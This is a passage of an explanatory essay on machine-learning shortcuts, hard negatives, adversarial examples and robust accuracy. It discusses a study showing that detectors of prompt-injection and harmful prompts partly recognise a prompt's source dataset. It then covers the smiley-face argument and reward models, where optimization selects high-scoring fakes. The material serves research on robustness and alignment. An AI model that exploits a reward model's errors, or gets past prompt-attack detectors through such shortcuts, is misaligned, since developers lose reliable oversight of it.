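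They then counted a model as right only if it scored both correct captions above the wrong one. DAC-LLM's accuracy on replaced words fell from 87.6% to 48.9%. Part of this drop comes from the stricter test, which lowers the expected accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 33.3%. The original CLIP lost 14.9 points, close to the 16.7 lost by guessing, but DAC-LLM lost 38.7. DAC-LLM's average scores also fit the explanation, at 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the wrong ones and 0.131 for the harmless rewordings.

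Kamath and colleagues measured how often each of seven retrained models ranked the wrong caption between the two correct ones. The retrained models made this error more often than the original CLIP in ten of fourteen comparisons and less often in the other four. Kamath and colleagues also argue that the oversensitivity spreads from one kind of edit to another, but the evidence for this is weak. Models trained on replaced words made the error on swapped words 23.2% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the original CLIP, and models trained on swapped words made it less often than CLIP on replaced words.

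Zhang, Baldridge and He had run into a similar problem while building PAWS. The people who corrected the scrambled sentences sometimes restored the original by accident, which produced pairs of identical sentences. The researchers removed these pairs from the test data but kept them in the training data, where they made up about 8% of the corpus. A model trained without them gave low similarity scores to identical sentences.

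### Negatives that reveal their source

Negatives can also share features because of who or what wrote them. This matters for retrievers, which score documents against a query in a search system. Developers usually find hard negatives by running a keyword search and taking high-ranking documents that nobody has labelled as relevant. Some of those documents are relevant, and a better retriever finds more of them. Language models can write irrelevant documents on request, which seems to avoid this problem.

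In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested retrievers on four search benchmarks, scoring them out of 100, with higher scores for ranking relevant documents near the top. Retrievers trained with random negatives averaged 62.8, and those trained with hard negatives from keyword search averaged 64.7. Those trained with only machine-written negatives averaged 1.7, probably because every irrelevant document in their training came from a language model and every relevant one came from the real collection. A retriever could then fit the labels by detecting machine-written text, which is useless for searching a collection of real documents.

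Mixing the two kinds did not solve the problem. With fifteen real negatives and three machine-written ones per query, the average was 63.1, worse than with the real ones alone. During training, the machine-written negatives soon became easy for the retriever, and their measured weight in the training objective fell by more than a factor of a thousand, while the real ones stayed hard. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the retriever had learned to recognise where a negative came from instead of why it was irrelevant.

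Badly written negatives could also be easy to spot, because they might have little to do with the query. But the researchers also tested more carefully constructed negatives, and a retriever trained with only these still scored near zero on two of the four benchmarks. This makes it more likely that the source itself was the problem. Detectors of generated images look for traces of a source on purpose, but here the researchers introduced the trace by accident when they made the training data.

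Their remedy, CausalNeg, has a language model list the requirements that a relevant document satisfies and then write a new document that violates exactly one of them. If the query concerns events in 2019, for example, the new document might describe events in 2017. The model also receives samples of real documents so that it can imitate their style. When documents were grouped by similarity, 24% of the simpler machine-written negatives fell into groups with no other kind of document, compared with 3% of those written with CausalNeg.

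If the machine-written negatives all receive similar scores, the score reveals their source. The second part therefore changes the training objective, adding an entropy term that spreads their scores out and a balancing term that keeps their total weight in proportion to their number. The aim is to reduce the mutual information I(Z; s), which measures how much a negative's score s reveals about its source Z. Even then, the text itself may still contain traces of its origin.

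The full method averaged 66.6 and beat training on real hard negatives alone on all four benchmarks, by an average of 1.9 points. That is about the same as the gain from replacing random negatives with real hard ones. On TriviaQA, training on real negatives alone scored 56.8. Better-written negatives without the new training terms scored 57.6, the new terms with the simpler negatives scored 57.1, and the better-written negatives and new terms together scored 59.0.

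### Holding out whole datasets

An example's source can also be a shortcut when no language model wrote the example. Researchers often train one classifier on several public datasets, which differ in format, topic and style. If some contain only positives and others only negatives, the classifier can label their examples correctly by recognising which dataset they came from.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examined this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as harmful requests or hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. The study combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was simple and read the language model Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations as it processed each prompt. It achieved an AUROC of 0.996 in the usual kind of test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets.

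Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests the classifier on each dataset in turn after training it on all the others. The overall AUROC was 0.912, which means a random malicious prompt had an 8.8% chance of scoring below a random harmless one, up from 0.4%. The gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points across four language models. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

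A classifier can easily tell which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the source among 18 datasets, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 5.6%. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. With the raw activations, which the main classifier used, it was right 89.1% of the time.

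A prompt's source dataset helps predict its label because 11 of the datasets contain only one kind of prompt. The published dataset sizes and label proportions imply that giving every prompt its dataset's more common label would be right for about 90% of all the prompts, without using any information about what makes a prompt malicious.

That does not prove the classifiers relied on the source. Fomin identified 14 features that looked like shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, which suggests that some of those directions also help to detect malicious prompts. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

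An omitted dataset may also contain kinds of attack that the others lack, and then accuracy can fall even if the classifier uses no shortcut. For example, two of the datasets consist of directly harmful requests. The classifier was right on 71.1% of these when Fomin left out one of the two at a time, but on only 44.6% when both were missing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing gives a better estimate of performance on a new source, but it does not explain the errors. It also uses previously collected attacks, so it cannot show how the classifier would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

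### Why hard negatives need matching positives

A hard negative is evidence against a shortcut only if it has the feature the shortcut relies on. Scrambled sentences exposed reliance on word overlap because they shared words with the original sentences but not their meaning. But if a feature appears only in the negatives, such as signs of editing or a language model's style, rejecting everything that has it never causes an error in training. Adding more negatives of the same kind only strengthens the association. The training set also needs positives with that feature.

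If the training data contain 1,000 correct, unedited captions and 1,000 edited ones that are wrong, a classifier can get all 2,000 right by rejecting every edited caption. Adding 1,000 edited captions that are still correct reduces that rule's score to 2,000 out of 3,000, so the classifier has to learn a better one. The training data need both kinds of edit. When Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP with correct edits (hard positives) but no wrong ones (hard negatives), it learned the opposite shortcut, that edits never matter.

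The best results came from training on both hard negatives and hard positives. Kamath and colleagues added one of each for 591,753 captions. Accuracy on the stricter test rose from 55.7% with hard negatives alone to 58.0% with both for replaced words, and from 60.5% to 61.1% for swapped words. The model also ranked the wrong caption between the two correct ones less often. The gains were small, and people scored 97% and 100% on the same tests. Hard positives removed one cause of harmless edits being rejected, but the model still often misinterpreted edits.

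The positives also have to resemble the negatives in how they were made. One of the earlier models was trained on hard negatives and looser paraphrases of the original captions. On the stricter test, its accuracy on replaced words was 45.0%, almost the same as the 44.5% scored by the version trained without paraphrases. On swapped words it was far worse, at 45.4% against 61.6%. A loose paraphrase does not look like a caption with one changed word, so training on it does little to stop the model from rejecting such captions. Even closely matched positives helped less on a kind of edit the model had not trained on. A model trained only on swaps, both harmful and harmless, scored 51.6% on replaced words, compared with 59.0% for one trained only on replacements.

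By the same reasoning, a developer who uses a language model to write irrelevant documents could have it write relevant ones too. TWIN's positive pairs do something similar by showing the same object from different viewpoints and in different lighting, so the model has to match the object despite those changes. But TWIN uses its generated images as negatives, so the model could still learn to label a pair "different" because of traces left by the image generator. Its gains on photographs of birds and animals show that it learned more than this shortcut.

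A supposedly harmless edit may change the correct label. Alavi uses a simplified mathematical model to calculate how many such mistakes a classifier can tolerate. If the feature that defines the category agrees with the label 99% of the time and the harmless edits vary every shortcut, the classifier can tolerate mistakes in up to half of its training examples. If the edits miss one shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time, the limit falls to about 4%.

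A single mistake in otherwise error-free training data can make a classifier rely on shortcuts if it trains until it fits every example. This is because the remaining shortcuts predict every label correctly, while the defining feature gets one wrong. In Alavi's simulation, one mistake among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy to zero on the inputs where the shortcuts were misleading. Penalising large weights during training made the classifier more tolerant of mistakes.

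Removing one shortcut can also cause new errors. In Alavi's model, the classifier adds up weighted votes from the defining feature and the shortcuts. Suppose the defining feature has weight 2, the image's background has weight 3 and a watermark has weight 2. If the background is misleading but the watermark is not, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the classifier is right. If further training teaches it to ignore the watermark, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and it is wrong. When both shortcuts are misleading, the same training raises the total from −3 to −1, but the classifier is still wrong.

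Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst-affected group of inputs never falls as the edits cover more shortcuts, though accuracy on other groups may fall. The classifier is right on every group once the defining feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. So a developer doesn't have to find every shortcut if the rest are weak enough. But the strength of an undiscovered shortcut is hard to judge, and an adversary who finds it first can put it in every fake.

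## Adversarial examples and the worst case

An adversary with access to a classifier can use a program to search for any change to an input that alters the classifier's answer, without having to guess which shortcuts the classifier uses. For ordinary image classifiers, the search almost always finds a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the result an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone chose because the classifier gets it wrong. PAWS uses look-alikes that were fixed in advance, whereas this search adapts to whichever classifier it attacks.

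### Robust accuracy

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. In the usual test, an attacker may change each number by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit that researchers write as 8/255. The classifier passes on a photograph only if it gives the correct label to the original and to every version within this limit. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs on which it passes:

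ordinary accuracy = P[f(x) = y]

robust accuracy = P[f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Here f is the classifier, x is a random test input, y is its correct label, δ is the change, and ε is the largest permitted change (in the sample-size guarantees, ε was an error rate). Both measures average over photographs, but robust accuracy takes the worst case around each one, so a single error among the versions within the limit counts as a failure. A photograph can have up to 17^3,072 such versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

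Ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy can differ greatly. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, a network with standard training has an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

Nobody can check every version of a photograph, so testers run strong attacks and count the photographs on which every attack fails. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Its scores are upper limits on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. For one defence on the leaderboard, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.5%, and further attacks reduced it to 7.4%.

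### Why small changes can have large effects

Researchers discovered adversarial examples in neural networks more than a decade ago but still don't agree on why they exist, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

One explanation is that classifiers rely on features that predict the label but are easy to alter. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that goes back to Andrew Ilyas and others in 2019. For inputs x with labels y of +1 or −1, a feature g is useful if the average of y·g(x) is at least some positive number ρ. It is robust if the average is still at least ρ after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. Suppose a faint texture averages +0.1 in photographs of cats and −0.1 in photographs of dogs, and an attacker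 can shift it by 0.3. The texture is useful but not robust. A classifier that adds up hundreds of such textures can be very accurate on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse all of them at once.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) mentions an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that supports this. Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images with wrong labels, after slightly altering each image so that an existing network would also give it that wrong label. The new classifier still worked on ordinary images with correct labels. Since the visible contents of the training images contradicted their labels, the alterations must have contained information that helps to classify real images.

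Other researchers point to the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose each input is a sequence of 3,072 fair coin flips, and a classifier is wrong only on sequences with at least 1,619 heads. Its error rate is about 0.15%. But about half of all sequences have 1,536 heads or more, and an attacker can make the classifier wrong on any of these by changing at most 83 flips, or 2.7% of the input. Real photographs are not sequences of independent coin flips, so the example shows only that a classifier can have a low error rate and still have errors close to many inputs.

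Gorton and Lewis favour a third explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features must therefore overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. This causes little trouble on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, raising those 50 by 0.2 each raises the first feature by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.

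Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, because nobody has a way to control superposition directly in such a network. They measured it indirectly, by how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust versions, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition.

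These explanations are compatible. Overlapping features could be one reason some predictive features are easy to alter, and an attacker can alter many of them at once when the input is high-dimensional.

### The images a network accepts with confidence

Salvatore and colleagues study which images a network confidently assigns to a class. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as the set of every possible image x for which the network's probability p(c | x) is above 0.9.

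They sample from this set by starting with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusting its pixels in the direction that most increases log p(c | x). After each adjustment, they reset any out-of-range value to the nearest limit. They stop once p(c | x) exceeds 0.9. With a standard network, the resulting "cats" still look like noise to a person.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

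(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If most of the variance lies in one direction, it is close to 1.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a collection of bigger photographs in 1,000 categories, the network's images occupied more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even when the researchers replaced the caption with gibberish.

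Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject. They propose that this also explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" region extends through nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog is close to some image in that region.

A toy model makes this more precise. It represents the accepted region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

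(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d of the directions, so each of those contributes its full 1/6. In the other d directions, a random image is typically about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of that distance beyond R counts.

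With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives about 11 for that case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Both figures are far below 512.

Even so, a squared distance of 50 is too far for the usual attack. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 moves it by a squared distance of only about 3. The toy model explains why more dimensions bring the region closer, but not why real networks have errors so close.

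### What the test on 18 networks shows

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds that have fewer dimensions and are farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%.

The manifolds' dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to a participation ratio of about 250 in the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise was close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, a few classes had participation ratios near 100, and their samples included recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The researchers also found both trends on ImageNet.

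This correlation does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness. Nobody reduced the dimension directly and then measured robust accuracy. The robust networks were all trained to resist small attacks, and that training could have produced both the lower dimension and the robustness. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21% although its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so substantial robustness is possible at a very high dimension. The results give less support to the stronger claim that robustness requires the dimension to fall to the human level.

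The sampling method also partly links the two measurements. If a network's accepted region is close to every noise image, the search stops almost immediately and returns an image that is still nearly pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly that of the standard network's samples. A short distance therefore leads to a high measured dimension, so the dimension adds less independent evidence than it seems to, though it is still remarkable that nearly any noise image is a tiny change away from being confidently classified as a cat.

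The comparison with people also has a weakness, because it sets everything a network accepts against typical photographs alone. People can recognise dogs in drawings and very grainy pictures too, so the set of images they would accept must be larger than the set of photographs in CIFAR-10, though it surely excludes most of the noise.

### Training on attacks

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, which adds the attacks to the training data. It chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

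min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where L is a measure of error. The inner maximum is an attack on training example xᵢ, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. In practice, a program approximates the inner maximum by taking several small steps that increase the error, returning to the permitted range after each step. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label, and the process repeats.

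Adversarial training constructs hard negatives automatically. If an attack slightly alters a photograph of a dog so that the network labels it a cat, the altered photograph becomes a negative for "cat" in the next round of training. The attack produces new negatives as the network changes, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing a fixed set. People do not have to check the labels, because the method assumes that such a small change never alters the correct one.

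Robustness seems to require much more data than ordinary accuracy. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which inputs follow bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions. According to Salvatore and colleagues, Schmidt's team proved that the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least in proportion to √d. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 photograph, so this bound is seven times as high for ImageNet. By contrast, the sample-size guarantee for a finite hypothesis class does not depend on the size of the input.

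The leaderboard is consistent with a large need for data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but the best networks also trained on millions of synthetic ones. These are selected results from RobustBench for attacks of up to 8/255:

| Training | Synthetic images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
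| Adversarial, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Adversarial, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks and training methods also changed over these years, so the extra images do not explain all of the improvement. The last row shows the best result on the leaderboard. Another network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. An attacker can still defeat the best network on more than a quarter of the photographs, with changes that would not fool a person.

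On ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leaderboard's best robust accuracy as 62.12%, from a network with 78.80% ordinary accuracy. That network uses the same add-on as the CIFAR-10 network whose score fell under a stronger attack, so its true robust accuracy may be lower. Networks outside the leaderboard may also be better. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports new ImageNet records from training very large models on images from the web.

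Making a classifier robust to adversarial examples usually makes it somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were less accurate on these images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

Lee and colleagues found that removing the CIFAR-10 images that networks learn most slowly improved ordinary training, and improved adversarial training more. An image close to the boundary between two classes is already difficult, and an attack can push it across. The network then fits it by memorising its label, which does not help with new images. They propose keeping these images but training the network to give less confident answers on them.

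### Why detecting attacks is no easy way out

A classifier might not need to label an altered image correctly if it could detect the alteration and reject the image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detection offers only a limited advantage over correct classification, although many researchers have regarded detection as the easier task.

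Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. A detector is robust on an original image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. He shows how to turn any detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

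Suppose an attacker changes x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. The new classifier first runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it, and the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label.

The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. It may find some other input x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

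d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector accepts x′, and x′ is within ε of x, so the detector's label for x′ must also be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The construction is impractical because nobody knows how to run its search quickly on a large neural network. For the same reason, results about how much computation robust learning needs do not carry over to detection. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that data currently seems to limit robustness more than computation does. If so, an impressive detector should be as surprising as the robust classifier that the construction would build from it.

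For example, a detector that is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255 implies that a classifier exists that is robust on 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr was writing, the best classifier trained without outside data was robust on about 79% at that distance. He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Their inventors had not mentioned such a breakthrough, and other researchers later defeated many of these detectors with better attacks.

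Detection can still be useful under the theorem, because a detector can be robust at twice the distance that a classifier can. The converse of the theorem also holds. A classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, again by an impractical search. The detector rejects an input if the classifier assigns different labels to points within ε/2 of it. The theorem covers only attacks that start from an ordinary input and stay within a fixed distance of it, so rejecting other kinds of unfamiliar input is a separate problem.

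### When a small change alters the correct answer

Robust accuracy is based on the assumption that a small change to an input never alters its correct label. Contrast pairs are designed to violate this assumption, since the two inputs differ only slightly but have different correct labels. A real positive and a careful fake may violate it in the same way.

Suppose a genuine banknote has a faint watermark that darkens the paper by 6 steps out of 255, and a forgery is identical except that it has no watermark. The two images are within 8/255 of each other, so a classifier that is robust at 8/255 on one of them has to misclassify the other. To tell them apart, a classifier has to respond to a change that the usual test requires it to ignore.

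The conflict extends to pairs up to 2ε apart. If the watermark darkens the paper by 12 steps, an image halfway between the notes is 6 steps from each. A classifier must label this image "genuine" to be robust on the genuine note and "forged" to be robust on the forgery, so it can be robust on only one, even if it labels both notes correctly. Its robust accuracy on a test set of such pairs therefore cannot exceed 50%. A detector could reject the halfway image and be robust on both notes, which explains Tramèr's factor of two.

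Euclidean distance has the same problem in different cases. By this measure, turning one black pixel white in a CIFAR-10 photograph is about as large a change as shifting all 3,072 numbers by 8/255. In an ImageNet photograph, turning about twelve black pixels white is equivalent to shifting every number by 4/255. Changing twelve pixels rarely matters in a picture of a dog, but it could turn a small printed 3 into an 8. No fixed distance can separate harmless changes from important ones in every category, because the category determines which changes matter.

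In 2020 Tramèr, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues used handwritten digits to demonstrate the conflict. They made small changes to images that, according to human judges, turned one digit into another. Networks that were robust to changes of that size, some of them provably, still gave the original answer. They called these images invariance-based adversarial examples. These exploit a classifier's lack of sensitivity to relevant changes, unlike the usual kind, which rely on it overreacting to irrelevant ones.

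Adversarial training can make this second problem worse because it keeps the original label on every altered image. This encourages the classifier to learn that small changes never matter, much as CLIP learned to ignore edits when Kamath and colleagues trained it only on harmless ones. Training could include small changes that do alter the label, with the correct new labels, and exclude them from the attacker's permitted range, but someone would have to know which changes those are.

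Robust networks can also classify images differently from people when the images are very unlike ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They took two classifiers at a time and searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that the two confidently placed in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". The search produced 1,008 pictures, and ten people chose between the two categories for each one.

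Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The average over the four classifiers had to be 50% whatever people chose, because the two networks always disagreed about these pictures and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The individual scores show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

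The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their choices matched people's 67.3% of the time on average, while two people's choices matched each other 81.3% of the time. Training against small changes to ordinary photographs had not given the networks the same category boundaries as people, and an adversary can search well beyond those photographs.

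## Searching for inputs that a classifier accepts

The attacks used to measure robust accuracy start from an ordinary photograph and make only small changes to it. A program can also generate many candidates from scratch and keep the one that a classifier scores highest. This search can end up returning mostly inputs that the classifier gets wrong, even if such mistakes are otherwise very rare and nobody intends to deceive the classifier.

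Suppose every candidate is either a real positive, whose score equals its quality, or a fake. Quality among the real ones follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One candidate in a million is a fake, which has quality 0 but scores above every real positive. The best-scoring of n candidates is a fake whenever the n include at least one, which has probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Candidates compared | Chance that the winner is a fake | Average quality of the winner |
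| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.0 |

The classifier is the same in every row, and an ordinary test would probably miss the fakes. At first, a larger search helps because it finds better real positives. The average quality peaks near 50,000 candidates and then falls as the search starts to select fakes instead.

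The search selects the fakes because they score highly. If they scored only 2, the best of 1,000 candidates would usually score higher, and a larger search would be even less likely to select them. So a common mistake with a middling score can be harmless under selection, but a large enough search will eventually select a very rare mistake with a top score.

### The smiley-face argument

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose "primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build this recogniser into more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards.

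In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends his earlier warning that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard had objected that a superintelligent machine's recogniser would be more accurate than people, so smiley faces would not fool it.

Yudkowsky's first premise is that many different rules fit the same labelled examples. In his illustration, the positives are photographs of smiles and the negatives are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these labels, and so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces. There are far more possible rules than possible images, because there are 2^N ways to divide N images into two groups.

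This premise is correct but proves little by itself, because the same count applies to an ordinary new photograph of a smile, and classifiers label those well. The outcome depends on which of the rules the learner tends to select, and Yudkowsky agrees that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

His second premise is that the learner's bias need not match ours. He argues that the boundary people want for "smile" depends on their purposes, and that they apply those purposes without noticing. Hibbard does not want a machine to make molecular smiley faces, so he finds it obvious that they are not smiles. Someone sorting artworks might find it just as obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although her smile is only paint.

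Learned biases have since matched human categories better than the essay suggested they would. Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of training a network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves, which he used as an example of misplaced faith in learning from examples. Networks that learn from the results of games now play chess far better than people, usually combined with a search through possible moves. Language models can also explain that nobody wants a galaxy of smiley faces.

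Both successes have limits as evidence about search. A chess program that trains by playing itself gets an exact label for every game, because the rules determine who won. If it overrates a position, it reaches that position, loses and corrects the mistake. There are no such rules for determining whether a person is happy. People have discussed the smiley-face example for years, so the language models' training text probably includes the right answer, whereas a search would look for examples that nobody has discussed.

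The third premise is that a powerful search will find inputs that the rules classify differently. Adversarial examples support this for image classifiers, which accept with high confidence a vast range of images that look like noise to people.

Hibbard replied that better recognition would close the gap. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he adds that Yudkowsky confuses reinforcement learning, a general framework for training by reward, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. This is a fair objection to blaming the whole framework for the predicted failures of one kind of network. But a better algorithm helps only if it removes the high-scoring mistakes or makes them too rare for the search to find. In the toy case, if fakes drop from one in a million to one in a billion, a search has to be a thousand times larger to produce the same result.

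In 2004 Hibbard changed the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would refine the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answers that the machine could then mass-produce things its classifier labels as people expressing agreement. Adding this feedback therefore helps only as long as expressions of agreement are harder to fake than happiness was.

### The most face-like face

People later disagreed about whether learned systems look for extreme inputs at all. Grace (2022) argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that machines had learned the complicated category of human faces well. Image generators produced convincing faces with nothing essential missing, so perhaps machines could learn human values too. Critics replied that if you asked such a system for the most face-like thing possible, the result would not look much like a human face.

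That request has two meanings. A generator learns which images are common among photographs of faces, and sampling from it produces a typical face. Even setting its random input to the most probable value gives a normal face. A classifier gives each image a score, and searching for the image with the highest score can produce something unlike any photograph. Grace's example shows that generators have learned what faces look like, but not that a face classifier's highest-scoring image would look like a face.

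Which meaning matters depends on how people use the system. Someone who wants a believable portrait needs a typical face. But someone who wants an excellent essay has to select for quality, because the most probable essay is not the best one, and that selection puts optimization pressure on whatever judges quality.

Many systems combine the two by sampling from a generator while favouring outputs with high scores. If the generator produces x with probability p(x) and the classifier gives it score s(x), one such method samples in proportion to

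p(x) · exp(βs(x)),

where β determines how much the score matters. At β = 0 the output is typical, and as β grows it approaches the highest-scoring output. Suppose that one output in a million is a fake and that every fake scores exactly 1 point more than every real positive. Fakes then make up about 0.015% of outputs at β = 5, about 2% at β = 10 and 99.8% at β = 20.

Staying close to typical outputs therefore protects against fakes, which is why generated faces look normal. It also limits what the system can achieve. A plan for doing something unprecedented is unlike past plans, so a strong preference for typical plans excludes it along with the fakes.

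The generated faces in the dispute also depended on a search against a classifier. StyleGAN, which made many of the best-known ones, trains a generator to produce images that a second network classifies as real photographs. The second network keeps training as well, with the generator's newest images as negatives. Nobody has to label these images by hand, because all of them are fake. If the second network stopped learning, the generator could learn to exploit that network's remaining errors.

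### Understanding a category and pursuing it

Participants in these disputes also disagreed about what the smiley-face argument claims. Some took it to mean that a machine could not learn from examples what people value, and others that a capable machine would understand what people value but would not care. The 2008 essay supports the first reading, since it describes the main problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good".

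In Hibbard's plan, developers train the recogniser while the machine is simple, then fix it in place as the source of reward. The machine may later understand happiness far better, but the recogniser will not change. The machine could then know that molecular smiley faces make nobody happy and still produce them, because they receive the highest scores. Hibbard's claim that a superintelligent machine would not be fooled is therefore plausible if it refers to the machine's understanding, but the recogniser that determines its reward could still be fooled.

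Learning ability still matters, because a recogniser that is accurate enough when developers stop training it leaves fewer mistakes for a later search to find. The critics' stronger point is that recognising good outcomes when someone describes them is a weaker ability than scoring them correctly under a search. A language model's sensible answer about smiley faces is evidence only of the first ability, and it does not show which outcomes the model would try to bring about.

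Yudkowsky ends with a hypothetical recogniser that accepts every human smile and nothing else. A weak machine rewarded by this recogniser could earn its reward only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could force their faces into permanent smiles. These would be real positives for "smile", so no hard negative could correctly exclude them. Improving the classifier would not fix the problem, because the mistake would lie in choosing smiles as the goal.

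### When the true score falls

Chatbot developers run this kind of search. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it gives a higher score to the answer people would prefer. Then they either generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n, or use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

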